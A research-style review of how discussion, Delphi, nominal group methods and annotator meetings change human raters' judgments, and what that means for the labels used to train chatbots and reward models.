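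Narrowing is itself a problem for a developer who wants the training signal to record disagreement. Suppose the six raters, who scored the letter 2, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 7, learn only that their median is 5.5. The rater who gave a 3 feels too far from the group and changes it to a 4. The soft label rises from 67% acceptable to 83%, though nobody has noticed anything new about the letter.

### Facts that only one person has

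Reasons help a group only if its members mention them. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether groups discuss facts that only one member knows, using a design now called a hidden profile. The experimenter gives every member the facts that favour a weaker option but divides the facts that favour the best option among the members, so only the group as a whole has enough information to find the best option.

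Suppose all six raters know that everything in the letter is true and that the daughter has looked after her mother for years. Each rater also knows one troubling fact that the others don't. One has noticed the dementia, another the cost of care, another a brother who knows nothing of the plan, and so on. If every fact counts equally, each rater sees two points in favour and one against, and approves, even though together they know of two points in favour and six against.

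Groups in these experiments often fail to find the best option. They spend more of the discussion on what everyone already knows than on facts only some members have, and they tend to choose the option that most members preferred at the start. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in 2012 and found that groups with divided facts were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had every fact. Dietrich and Spiekermann's simulations, in which widely held evidence crowds out the rest, show how this can happen even without social pressure.

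This is a poor argument for pooling, because a private vote on the letter would approve it six to nothing. It is still often taken as an argument against discussion. Groups in hidden-profile experiments usually do badly compared with what they could have achieved, whereas Navajas and colleagues compared groups with the average of their members. Experimenters also arrange the facts so that members start out agreeing on the wrong answer. Nobody knows how often real labelling tasks have this structure, though it seems most likely in long chats, where different raters skim different parts.

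A developer could reduce the risk by asking each rater to list what they noticed before anyone gives a verdict. People in the estimation experiments knew more easily what to ask, because someone estimating the number of steps in a staircase would naturally ask how many floors there are, whereas nothing about the letter prompts a rater to ask whether the daughter has a brother.

### Moral dilemmas pull groups in different directions

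Most experiments on moral discussion use variants of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Researchers call pulling the lever the utilitarian answer, because utilitarianism judges acts by their consequences for everyone. They call not pulling it the deontological answer, after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would save more lives. Experimenters treat neither answer as correct.

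Navajas and colleagues applied their method to moral questions in *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (2019). They asked live crowds in two countries, with 3,288 people in the first study and 582 in the second, to rate how acceptable controversial actions were. People then formed groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. The groups that succeeded often included members who were unsure of their extreme views and one who was confident in a moderate view. These confident moderates had the most influence on the agreed rating.

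The researchers interpret this as mediation, and they may be right. But they did not assign people to be moderate or confident, so something else about these groups could explain why they agreed.

For *Many Heads Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2022), Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami asked groups of four or five people to judge moral dilemmas privately, then jointly, then privately again. The joint judgments were more utilitarian than the members' private judgments before or after the discussion. In a second experiment, held online, participants also reported less anxiety during and after the discussion. The researchers suggest that deciding together relieves some of the stress of approving a harmful act.

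If they are right, people changed their answers more because they were in a group than because of the arguments they heard. Comparing the group's answers with the later private judgments suggests that people endorsed some answers together that they would not give alone. A developer who recorded only the group's answers would train a chatbot on views that the participants partly took back in private.

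In Japan, judgments moved the other way. Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura (2022), in *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, gave the lever problem to 119 female undergraduates. Each student gave her own answer three times, first within five seconds, then with no time limit, and finally after about five minutes of discussion in a group of three or four. The number who would pull the lever fell from 63 (52.9%) to 52 (43.7%) after reflection and to 44 (37.0%) after discussion.

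More than half of the fall happened before the students discussed the case. Every student went through the same steps in the same order, and no comparison group answered a third time without discussion, so some or all of the last seven points of the fall might have come from further thought or from being asked again. Between the first two answers, the students also rated statements about the case, including one about taking away a person's human rights, which may have suggested that objection to them. The analysis treats the students as independent even after they had talked, which makes the last part of the fall look more certain than it is.

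Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to reluctance to be responsible for a death, which students reported more strongly after the discussion than at the start. They connect this reluctance to the harm a bad reputation does in Japanese society. However, students also agreed more with statements about individual rights and dignity after the discussion, and this agreement predicted their final answers too. The experiment had no participants from other countries, so it cannot show that the pattern is specific to Japan.

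The difference between this result and Keshmirian's may reflect what each experiment recorded, as well as culture. Keshmirian's groups gave a joint verdict, for which no one member was responsible, whereas the Japanese students each said what they would do with the lever shortly after hearing their classmates' views. Discomfort about causing harm could explain both results if a shared verdict eases it and answering individually after a group discussion increases it. A researcher could test this by having groups hold the same discussion, then randomly assigning half of the groups to give a joint verdict and the other half to give individual ones.

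### Convergence with and without an answer key

People's answers moved closer together in both the Buenos Aires groups and Lorenz's experiment. The answers improved in Buenos Aires, but the average answer in Lorenz's experiment did not. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by checking against the correct answers, which they don't have for moral questions.

Private moral judgments converge after discussion. In *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups*, Sobeh and Shamay-Tsoory (2025) studied 47 groups of four people in Haifa, who privately rated ten moral dilemmas from 1 to 8. Each group had 140 seconds to discuss each dilemma and agree on a rating, then everyone rated it again in private. The average variance of the private ratings within a group fell from 5.9 to 3.4, and the second ratings were much closer than the first to the rating the group had agreed on.

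The groups discussed all ten dilemmas, so there is no undiscussed set for comparison like the one in Buenos Aires. This matters less than it does for the Japanese study, because answering a question twice may well make someone more cautious but seems unlikely to draw four people toward the particular rating their group chose. A more serious limit is that participants gave their private ratings within 30 seconds of seeing the dilemma again. Some may have repeated the agreed rating because they still remembered it or did not want to contradict themselves.

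The researchers also measured brain activity and report that groups converged more when their members' activity was more synchronised in a region involved in language. The link was barely significant with one measure of blood oxygen and absent with another. Even a firm link would not show whether people understood one another's reasons or gave way.

*Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers* (Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay-Tsoory, 2025), a second paper based on the same experiment, compared discussions in which all four members started on the same side with discussions in which they did not. Members of like-minded groups moved further toward the ends of the scale. Arguments for both sides came up in 65% of the mixed discussions but in only 28% of the like-minded ones. Persuasive arguments theory predicts this pattern. Anyone who forms panels at random from a narrow pool of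 raters risks the same shift, since 23% of these discussions were like-minded by chance alone.

Yet discussion can bring people's opinions closer together without making them more extreme. Souma, Shibata and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of controversial contexts on opinion changes through discussion*, asked 128 Japanese students about a real dispute over contaminated soil. The government removed large amounts of it after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and the law requires its final disposal outside Fukushima Prefecture by 2045. Students read balanced material that experts had reviewed, then spent 40 minutes in groups of four deciding whether to approve this. The researchers told members of half the groups to defend their own positions and win the others over, and members of the other half to examine both sides together.

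Private opinions within groups converged overall, but the groups' averages did not generally move toward the extremes or the middle. By the researchers' index, 18 of the 32 groups became more extreme, 13 became more moderate and one did not change. Of the 17 groups that started with a majority and chose to approve or disapprove, 15 followed that majority, much as the Phoenix juries did on whether to punish.

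The instructions made no significant difference to how far opinions moved or converged. This is weak evidence that the style of discussion doesn't matter, because there were only 16 groups of each kind, and only 22 of the 64 students told to argue for their own side correctly identified that as their task when asked. Most students had known nothing about the soil beforehand, and none came from Fukushima, so they may have had little to defend. Souma and colleagues also cite experiments by Grönlund and colleagues and by Strandberg and colleagues, in which discussion rules did more to prevent polarization than mixing people of different opinions.

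The instructions did seem to affect how people felt about the result. Students who had examined both sides together rated their group's decision 5.6 out of 7 on average, against 4.8 for those told to argue. But only the cooperative groups' answer sheets let them write in a decision of their own, and six of the 16 did, with proposals such as sharing the soil across the wider Tohoku region. The competitive groups had to approve, disapprove or leave the matter undecided, and five left it undecided. The extra option may explain much of the difference in satisfaction. Like the competitive groups, raters who can only mark the letter acceptable or unacceptable can't propose an alternative. They might agree more readily if they could write that the chatbot should help once the mother has seen her own solicitor.

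## Delphi and nominal group methods

When people discuss a case, they hear one another's reasons, but they also learn who is confident, who is senior and what most of the group thinks, which can put pressure on them to conform. The Delphi method and the nominal group technique are designed to share the reasons with less of that pressure.

### How Delphi works

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, developed Delphi in the early 1950s. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The first anonymous answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and further questionnaires narrowed them to between 167 and 360. Nobody could check whether the experts had moved closer to the truth. Dalkey and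 Helmer described the experiment publicly in 1963 and said the method aimed to obtain the most reliable consensus of expert opinion.

*Quantification and Utilization of Subjectively Determined Data* (Haynes, 1966) describes RAND's questionnaires, which asked each expert to explain his reasoning, list the factors he thought relevant, estimate them, and say what data would help him answer better. Between rounds, the organisers passed on the data experts had requested and the factors others had raised. They tried to conceal the other experts' answers so that people would respond only to the considerations.

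Later exercises did show people the group's numbers. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, sets out a typical one:

1. Each participant privately answers a numerical question.
2. The organiser sends everyone the median and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers, and invites revisions.
3. Participants whose answers are still far from the median, for example outside the middle half, write down their reasons. The organiser summarises these for everyone and collects counterarguments.
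4. Participants read the counterarguments and answer again. The organiser reports the final median, and nobody has to agree with it.

### How a nominal group works

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven published the nominal group technique in 1971 as a way to plan public programmes. Members sit together and silently write down ideas. The technique is called "nominal" because at this stage they are a group in name only. They then take turns reading out one idea at a time, and a recorder writes each one where everyone can see it, until the lists run out. The group discusses the ideas to clarify them. Each member then privately ranks or rates the ideas, and the organiser combines the votes.

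Each step in either method targets a fault of open discussion and has a cost.

| Step | Fault it targets | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi: anonymous answers | Deference to a dominant member | Knowing which participant has relevant experience |
| Delphi: private first answers | Anchoring on the first speaker | The chance to settle what the question means |
| Delphi: feedback through an organiser | Irrelevant and repetitive talk | Quick questions, and control over how one's reasons reach the others |
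| Delphi: reasons from people far from the median | Loss of minority reasons | Reasons held by people in the middle |
| Delphi: median as the group's answer | Pressure to agree | A compromise that members work out together |
| Nominal group: silent writing | Anchoring on the first speaker | Ideas that another person's remark would have prompted |
| Nominal group: one idea per turn | Dominance by talkative members, and loss of minority reasons | Anonymity |
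| Nominal group: discussion limited to clarification | Long arguments over one idea | A full test of each reason |
| Nominal group: private vote | Pressure to agree in public | An explanation of the final votes |

### The letter about the house under each method

Suppose the six raters judge the letter by Delphi (the scores and reactions here are invented). In the first round they give it 2, 3, 5, 6, 6 and 7, so the organiser reports a median of 5.5 and quartiles of 3 and 6. The raters who gave a 2 and a 7 fall outside that range and have to explain their scores. One writes that the user mentioned her mother's dementia, and the other that the daughter has looked after her mother for years. Everyone reads both reasons and scores the letter again.

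| First score | Reaction to the feedback | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stands by the point about dementia | 2 |
| 3 | Feels too far from the median | 4 |
| 5 | Rereads the chat and finds the message about dementia | 3 |
| 6 | Also finds the message | 4 |
| 6 | Thinks the dementia makes no difference | 6 |
| 7 | Accepts that the dementia matters a little | 6 |

The median falls to 4, but the quartiles are still 3 and 6. The soft label is still 67% acceptable because two raters have switched sides in opposite directions. The one who moved from 5 to 3 had learned something, while the one who moved from 3 to 4 had only seen the median. The organiser could discover this difference by asking everyone who moved why they did, but Dalkey's typical procedure asks only people far from the median.

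The same rule can leave facts unreported. If the rater who gave a 5 had noticed a brother who doesn't know about the plan, nobody would have asked her about it. The rule also gives extra work to people whose ratings are far from the median, which they can avoid by moving their ratings closer to it.

Now suppose the six raters form a nominal group, starting from the same private scores. They write in silence and then read out one point each: the dementia, the cost of care, the brother, the accuracy of the letter, the daughter's years of help, and the mother's old wish to pass on the house. Someone asks how serious the dementia is, and another rater reads the message aloud. Their final private scores are 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 6. The median is 3, and only 33% find the letter acceptable.

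In this version, everyone learned about the brother and the cost of care. But the six scores might have been the same if a rater had read the message aloud in an outraged voice, and the votes alone would not distinguish the two cases.

### Which method gives more accurate answers?

RAND tested Delphi mainly on almanac questions, whose answers the researchers knew and the participants did not. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports ten experiments with 14 groups of 11 to 30 UCLA students, who gave about 13,000 answers. More often than not, face-to-face discussion made a group's estimates less accurate and anonymous feedback made them more accurate.

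Dalkey's 1967 paper describes an earlier trial in which ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered half of 20 questions by questionnaire and half in a structured discussion. In the discussions, a leader listed the relevant facts on a blackboard, the group devised several ways to work out the answer, and its members then agreed on a figure. Dalkey had expected discussion to do better because it lets people exchange more information, but the questionnaire answers were, if anything, slightly more accurate. The difference was significant on only one measure. He concluded that the median of anonymous guesses at the start would have been more accurate than the figure each group agreed on.

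This fits poorly with the finding by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues that groups estimate better when they break a question into parts, since Dalkey's groups did something similar. But there were only two groups, so one domineering student could have affected half the discussions. The questionnaire answers were also less accurate in the fourth round than in the second. Dalkey could not tell whether the students were tired or had run out of useful information and were changing their answers aimlessly.

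Other researchers found that talking helped. In 1973 David Gustafson and colleagues asked people to judge how strongly a piece of evidence favoured one possibility over another. They compared four methods: working alone, open discussion, a form of Delphi in which people exchanged written estimates, and a procedure in which people estimated privately, talked, then estimated privately again. The last method was the most accurate, and Delphi was the least accurate.

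The version of Delphi matters here because Gustafson's groups exchanged estimates without the written reasons that RAND's experts had supplied. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright point out that many laboratory studies simplified the method in this way, and that most used students answering almanac questions. Across the literature, they counted twelve studies in which Delphi was more accurate than statistical groups and two in which it was less accurate, with two ties. Delphi was more accurate than open discussion in five comparisons and less accurate in one, also with two ties. They found no consistent advantage over other structured methods, including the procedure Gustafson favoured.

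A count of wins doesn't show how large the gains were. It also doesn't show whether people learned from the feedback or just benefited from answering twice. In an experiment Dalkey describes, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw feedback and answered again, while a control group of 11 reconsidered their answers without feedback. The control group's answers were as accurate and, on most questions, converged about as much. In 1982, David Boje and Keith Murnighan reported that accuracy rose when people reconsidered alone and fell in Delphi and nominal groups.

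In the most direct modern comparison, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong (2011) assigned 227 participants to open meetings, nominal groups, Delphi groups or prediction markets, in which people trade on the answer. They ran 11 groups of each kind, and each group answered ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four methods. Delphi matched open meetings on eight questions and beat them on two. It was also more accurate than the plain average of people's earlier private estimates, whereas nominal groups improved on that average only slightly.

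Graefe and Armstrong chose a task in which no member held information that the others needed. This keeps differences in information from confounding the comparison, but it excludes hidden profiles, where members do hold such information and a method that makes everyone list what they noticed should help most.

In *Delphi Assessment*, also published by RAND, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. He recommended replacing it with rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps for informally generating ideas. The later studies partly address this criticism for factual questions, because they compared Delphi with alternatives and checked the answers.

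#### Estimate, talk, estimate again

In several later protocols, people answer privately, discuss the question openly, and then answer privately again. Australian researchers developed one of these, the IDEA protocol, for expert judgment. People investigate a question and estimate alone, see one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, discuss them with a facilitator, and make a second private estimate. The organiser then averages the second estimates. Anca Hanea and colleagues tested the protocol on geopolitical forecasts and reported in 2017 that discussion improved accuracy.

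The experiment by Navajas and colleagues in Buenos Aires followed a similar sequence, except that groups also had to agree on a figure before members gave their second private answers. In both designs, the researcher keeps each person's two answers and can see who changed their answer. This record is probably more useful to a developer than a verdict from open discussion, though it requires one extra question per rater. But people can still defer to a confident speaker during the discussion, and their private second scores may carry that influence into the training signal.

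### What moves people when there is no correct answer

These comparisons have included far fewer value questions than factual ones. In the 1969 report, Dalkey says that his results concern factual material, and that value judgments tend to be vaguer and have less evidence behind them.

In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq tested these methods on a question with no correct answer to check against. They asked 60 groups of seven to define the job of a student dormitory counsellor, with each group using the nominal group method, Delphi or open discussion. The two structured methods produced more ideas than open discussion, and members of nominal groups were the most satisfied. A group with more ideas is less likely to overlook something, but the number of ideas doesn't show whether the group weighed them sensibly.

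Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant used Delphi to set priorities for teacher education in Virginia, and tested whether a displayed rating can change people's ratings by itself. They told participants that others had rated one goal highly, when the group had actually rated it below average. In the next round, the group rated it well above average. This change counts as drift because no new argument explains it. The result covers only one goal in one survey, and perhaps few participants cared about that goal.

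Dalkey's factual experiments fit this result. He found that the size of a person's revision depended on how far the first answer was from the group's median and how far it was from the truth. People must be picking up or recalling something relevant if distance from the truth matters, but they may also be conforming, since distance from the median matters too. The earlier experiment with a control group gave another sign of conformity. After feedback, the middle half of the answers fell within its original range on all 20 questions, compared with only 13 without feedback.

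People seem to revise their judgments less when they see other people's reasons than when they see only statistics, but their revisions are better. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some forecasters other people's reasons, gave some only a statistical summary, and asked others to answer again with neither. Those who received reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes tended to improve accuracy. The other two groups made larger changes without a similar improvement.

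A developer could run the same comparison on value judgments by randomly assigning raters to see reasons, the median, both or neither. If the median alone moved scores as far as the reasons did, the developer would have reason to hide the median. RAND's original practice of passing on considerations without answers would then be a better model than the later practice. Hiding the median also has a drawback, since a rater who learns that five careful people disagree with her has some reason to reread the chat.

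#### Clinical panels

The most extensive practical record of these methods comes from medicine. Panels that write treatment guidelines have to decide whether a treatment's expected benefit is worth its risks, which is partly a question of fact and partly one of value. In a method that RAND developed with UCLA, experts, usually nine of them, privately rate from 1 to 9 how appropriate a treatment is for a given type of patient. They then meet, each with their own scores and the anonymous distribution of the group's scores, discuss the differences, and rate privately again.

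Paul Shekelle and colleagues (1998) tested whether different panels reach the same conclusions. They gave the same patient descriptions to three separate panels for each of two kinds of treatment, procedures that restore blood flow to the heart and hysterectomy. Agreement about overuse had a kappa of about 0.5 for both, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The panels had the same mix of specialties, so even similar experts using a careful method often disagreed about individual types of patient.

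Changing the mix of panelists shifts the results further. Ian Coulter and colleagues (1995) compared an all-chiropractor panel with a mixed panel on when spinal manipulation is appropriate for back pain. The chiropractors considered it appropriate in more situations. Anonymity and private voting could not correct this, because the difference came from the views and experience members brought with them. A chatbot developer who chose raters from one profession or one country would face the same problem.

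### Consensus thresholds and minorities

Many organisers declare consensus when a fixed share of participants agree. Cacciamani, Eppler and colleagues (2023), in *Development of the ChatGPT, Generative Artificial Intelligence and Natural Large Language Models*, planned to use such a threshold in setting rules for the use of generative AI in research. They wanted at least 200 participants to rate proposed rules anonymously in up to three rounds, with feedback between rounds. Rules that reached 80% agreement would go forward to a final meeting.

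Under the plan, participants can vote again only on rules that fail in the first round and that the organisers then reword. This saves time and keeps later social pressure from affecting rules that people agreed on independently. But if someone raises a serious objection in the second round to a rule that passed with 81%, participants cannot withdraw their support in another anonymous vote, although the final meeting could still reconsider the rule.

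With an 80% agreement threshold, a panel of 200 can reach consensus with up to 40 people opposed, whether they are scattered individuals or include nearly every journal editor on the panel. The threshold is also unreliable in small panels. If 70% of the public would endorse a principle, a random panel of six has about a 42% chance of including at least five people who endorse it, which is enough to pass the threshold.

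A rule about disagreement can prevent some of this. In the clinical method, a median of 7 or more normally makes a treatment "appropriate". Suppose nine experts give scores of 1, 2, 3, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7 and two-thirds of the panel approve, but the panel records the treatment as "uncertain" because at least three scores fall in the bottom third of the scale and at least three in the top third. Three opponents can therefore block a verdict, which is useful when they know something the others don't but harmful if they are merely stubborn.

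Minority views can also disappear from a Delphi when the people who hold them drop out. Michael Bardecki reported in 1984 that participants with more extreme views were more likely to do so. If the two raters who gave the letter a 2 and a 3 stop responding, the remaining scores are 5, 6, 6 and 7. The median rises from 5.5 to 6 and the soft label from 67% to 100%, without anyone changing their mind. An organiser who compares only the averages of successive rounds would mistake this for persuasion. Comparing the first and last scores of the people who finished would avoid this mistake but would not recover the missing objections.

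### Uses in AI work

Some proposals apply these methods to AI companies rather than to their models' replies. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) suggest grading companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Their rubric has seven criteria, such as credibility and transparency, each graded from A to F. One of their three proposed grading procedures is a "Delphi study", in which graders complete a survey, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. Because the graders talk to each other, this is closer to an estimate-talk-estimate procedure than to RAND's method, which kept participants apart. The paper's sample grades only illustrate the format.

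Other researchers add a language model to a human panel. Speed and Metwally (2025), working at Google, tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*. The model reproduced 95% of the conclusions from six published sources of expert consensus on health. The researchers restricted it to evidence available before each panel met, but it may have seen the conclusions in training, so this figure could partly reflect memory. In a new comparison on insomnia, the model agreed in direction with six human experts on 95% of 20 items.

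Speed and Metwally then had panels of six senior experts and the model judge training advice in one round, with written justifications. They argue that the usual consensus thresholds of 70% or 80% can overstate agreement and suppress useful dissent. Their alternative also considers the justifications, so experts who give different ratings can count as being in "conditional consensus" if they had different circumstances in mind. For example, all six raters might accept the letter if the mother has her own solicitor and reject it otherwise, but a split vote would conceal that agreement. However, one facilitator decides whether the justifications are compatible, and a generous facilitator could find consensus among people who would reject that description of their views. The panellists could check this by voting on the conditional statement itself.

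Language models have also replaced the human experts altogether. In *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025), a single model, GPT-4o-mini, played both the organiser and a panel of experts with randomly assigned nationalities and careers. The study ran five rounds of questions about the future of generative AI, even if the answers agreed earlier. Bertolotti and Mari consider bandwagon effects negligible because the simulated experts do not differ in strength of personality. That removes one source of social pressure, but the model may still shift its answer toward a number because that number is in its prompt.

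Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used the same model to simulate 50 experts in 40 roles and estimate how likely various doubts about a safety case were to be correct. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Each simulated expert gave a probability and then saw a summary of the others' answers. The process stopped when the standard deviation fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. In one estimate, the panel gave a 67% probability that developers have incentives not to shut a system down.

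As a check, Barrett and colleagues gave the panel 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched the actual frequency of events more closely than the site's human forecasts did. Panelists also tended to disagree with each other more on questions the panel got wrong, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Neither check covers value judgments, which no later event settles.

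Fifty copies of one model are also a poor substitute for fifty people. If the copies' errors had a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, averaging their answers would reduce the variance by only about 20% compared with a single copy. Giving the copies different roles and sampling more randomly may lower the correlation, but they still share their training. A newer model might forecast better without making the panel any more varied.

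Barrett and colleagues also give more weight to simulated experts whose answers change little between rounds. This penalises an expert that rightly changes its answer after reading a decisive reason. If the six raters' second scores were weighted this way, the rater who stayed at 2 and the one who stayed at 6 would count most, and the two who found the message about dementia would count least.

None of these projects produced training labels. Alaga and colleagues proposed a way to grade company policies, and Cacciamani and colleagues planned guidelines for researchers. The others produced exercise advice, forecasts, and probabilities for safety arguments. A developer could adapt the methods that use human panels by recording each rater's first score, reasons and final score for a reply or a proposed principle. If the panel were instead made up of copies of one language model, a reward model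 trained on their scores would mostly learn how that model judges cases, even if the prompts assigned the copies different nationalities and careers.

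## Raters who discuss before they label

Researchers who study annotation have had raters argue about individual labels, which is closer to what a chatbot developer needs than an expert panel's advice. Much of this work predates 2025 and relied on crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for a few cents each. Some tasks had an answer key, which let the researchers measure accuracy, but on the rest they could measure only how closely the raters agreed.

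### Arguing toward a known answer

In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers who had disagreed about whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The workers followed rules under which a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official does not automatically count as living in her city.

Each worker first answered alone and wrote a justification. Two workers who disagreed then talked in a chat window until they agreed or one of them ended the discussion. In a comparison group, workers read one written argument for the other answer and could then change their answer. Average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points after discussion and by 6.8 points after the written argument. The experiment used only 23 questions, all chosen because they were difficult.

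In a second task, workers had to find the one word in a list that was related to some clues and unrelated to others. Twelve workers raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8% by discussing seven such puzzles. Chen and colleagues had designed each puzzle to have a single best answer and had checked that their expert testers all accepted it.

Both tasks were unusually well suited to argument. Workers used the residence rules' short names in most of their discussions, so one worker could point to a rule the other had missed. In the puzzle task, workers earned a bonus for ending a discussion with the correct answer. Raters judging the letter about the family house could also point to rules if the developer had written a detailed policy. Without one, they would have to argue about what the rule should be, and the developer could not pay them a bonus for getting it right.

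Chen and colleagues also read the transcripts to see why workers changed their answers. In the residence task, they attributed 79% of the changes to a convincing argument, 18% to a better understanding of the rules and 3% to agreement on what a concept in the question meant. In the puzzles, where people can understand "related" in many ways, agreement on a concept's meaning accounted for 28% of the changes. The workers may also have learned from the discussions. On new questions they answered alone, those who had discussed scored 73.9%, against 66.7% for workers who had seen no arguments, but the difference was not statistically significant.

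### Unclear terms and missing context

Raters often disagree because nobody has told them what the question means. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) gives the example of asking whether an image contains a dog. Workers may not know whether to count a wolf, a wax model or a toy. The right answer depends on who is asking. Someone building a self-driving car wants to find animals the car should avoid, while an online shop may want toys included.

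Pradhan and colleagues resolved such cases without discussion. Workers searched for images that the instructions didn't clearly cover, the customer who had ordered the labels ruled on some of them, and the rulings became examples in the instructions. Other workers then labelled images more accurately, as measured against expert labels. The workers could have found the same gap in the instructions through discussion, but they could not have learned what the customer wanted.

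Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested separate remedies for missing context and for disagreement. Their raters scored the similarity of 50 word pairs and the toxicity of 50 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Each rater marked the lowest and highest scores they would accept instead of giving a single score. A wide range means the rater is unsure. If one rater would accept 1 to 2 for the letter and another would accept 6 to 7, both are fairly sure, but they disagree.

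Some raters saw only the items. Others also saw context, either an example sentence for each word or the message that a comment replied to. A third set received extra guidelines drawn from discussions among 40 other workers. Those workers had met in groups of two or three to discuss items they had rated differently, and could not leave until someone had proposed a rule to prevent similar disagreements. After removing duplicates, Chen and Zhang added 11 of these rules to the instructions.

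| Measure | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in uncertainty on the most ambiguous items, with context | 21.4% | 25.7% |
| Drop in disagreement on the most disputed items, with guidelines | 22.2% | 11.2% |
| Rise in disagreement across all items, with context | 2.1% | 3.5% |

The first two rows are each based on only five items per task, the top tenth. Items picked for extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, even without a remedy. This should have happened under either remedy, but only context significantly reduced uncertainty on the most ambiguous items, and only the guidelines significantly reduced disagreement on the most disputed ones.

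The rises in the last row did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance, but they make sense. A rater who can't tell whether a comment is a joke will accept a wide range of scores. Once she has read the message it replied to, she may be sure it was an insult, while another rater is equally sure it was fair criticism. Similarly, raters who all read the message about the mother's dementia could disagree more about the letter because they no longer hedge.

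Across all 50 items, the guidelines had no significant effect on either measure. Some were narrow, and others introduced a new term that raters had to interpret, such as "condescending". On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines reduced disagreement but made individual raters less sure, perhaps by drawing their attention to meanings they had not considered.

The raters who used the guidelines had never met the people who wrote them, so a forceful speaker could not have swayed them directly. But a guideline can also produce agreement without persuading anyone. One of the toxicity guidelines was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." A rater who thinks an attack on a policy can demean the people it protects would have to set that view aside to follow this guideline. Chen and Zhang measured how much the guidelines reduced uncertainty and disagreement, but had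 no answer key for checking whether the new ratings were better.

### Meetings that bring labels closer together

Other projects hired a few raters for longer and had them meet regularly. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues had seven Americans label 11,973 comments from news sites for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. The raters debated the definitions and helped revise them during three 90-minute training sessions. They then labelled alone but met every week to go over hard cases.

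The researchers compared the results with an earlier dataset of similar size, in which crowdworkers had labelled comments without such meetings. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over five qualities, alpha was 0.248 higher for the raters who met. For curiosity, it was 0.625, compared with 0.193 in the earlier dataset.

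Discussion was only one of several differences between the two projects. The seven raters had passed an interview, earned $15 to $18 an hour and worked on the same definitions for ten weeks. Clearer definitions also raised agreement without discussion between raters. In two pilot studies with crowdworkers, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 with the first definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 after the researchers refined them.

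The seven raters were also politically alike. None placed themselves at or right of centre, and one admitted that it was hard to stay unbiased about far-right politics. A more mixed group might have argued longer about what counts as moral outrage. To limit the influence of raters' own opinions, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues asked them to judge what each comment's author had felt and intended. That makes agreement easier to reach, but a chatbot developer usually wants to know what the raters themselves find acceptable.

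*The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from a single meeting. The researchers hired five graduate students in political science to annotate comments that French citizens had sent to a national consultation in 2019. The students marked where each argument began and ended, and labelled each part as a proposal, an opinion or a reason. A third of the way through, four of them met to discuss comments they had marked differently, and the fifth received a written report.

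After the meeting, agreement on where the arguments were rose from 0.74 to 0.83 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, or from 0.69 to 0.80 with a different way of averaging. Average agreement on whether a part was a proposal, an opinion or a reason hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.66, although the median rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Lequeu and colleagues had no comparison group that kept working without a meeting, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The students also never had to say whether a citizen's proposal was good, so the result concerns how they used terms rather than their values.

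### When the disagreement is about values

In 2018, Mike Schaekermann and colleagues had crowdworkers discuss their answers in group chats, and found that whether discussion could resolve a disagreement depended partly on why the workers had disagreed. Chen and Zhang draw on such work when they advise giving people any missing context before asking them to discuss a case, since discussion may fail if nobody knows what happened.

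Suppose the two raters who gave the letter a 2 and a 3 were judging whether the daughter should send it, while the other four were judging whether a chatbot may write it. Once the group clears up the misunderstanding, those two raters change their scores to 5. The soft label rises from 67% acceptable to 100%, and the developer loses no information about the raters' values.

Now suppose everyone had understood the question, but the two raters object to a chatbot helping anyone get property out of a parent. The group adopts a rule that any truthful and legal letter is acceptable. Both raters follow the rule and change their scores to 5, so the soft label again rises to 100%, even though a third of the raters still object. A reward model trained on that label would learn that letters like this are uncontroversial.

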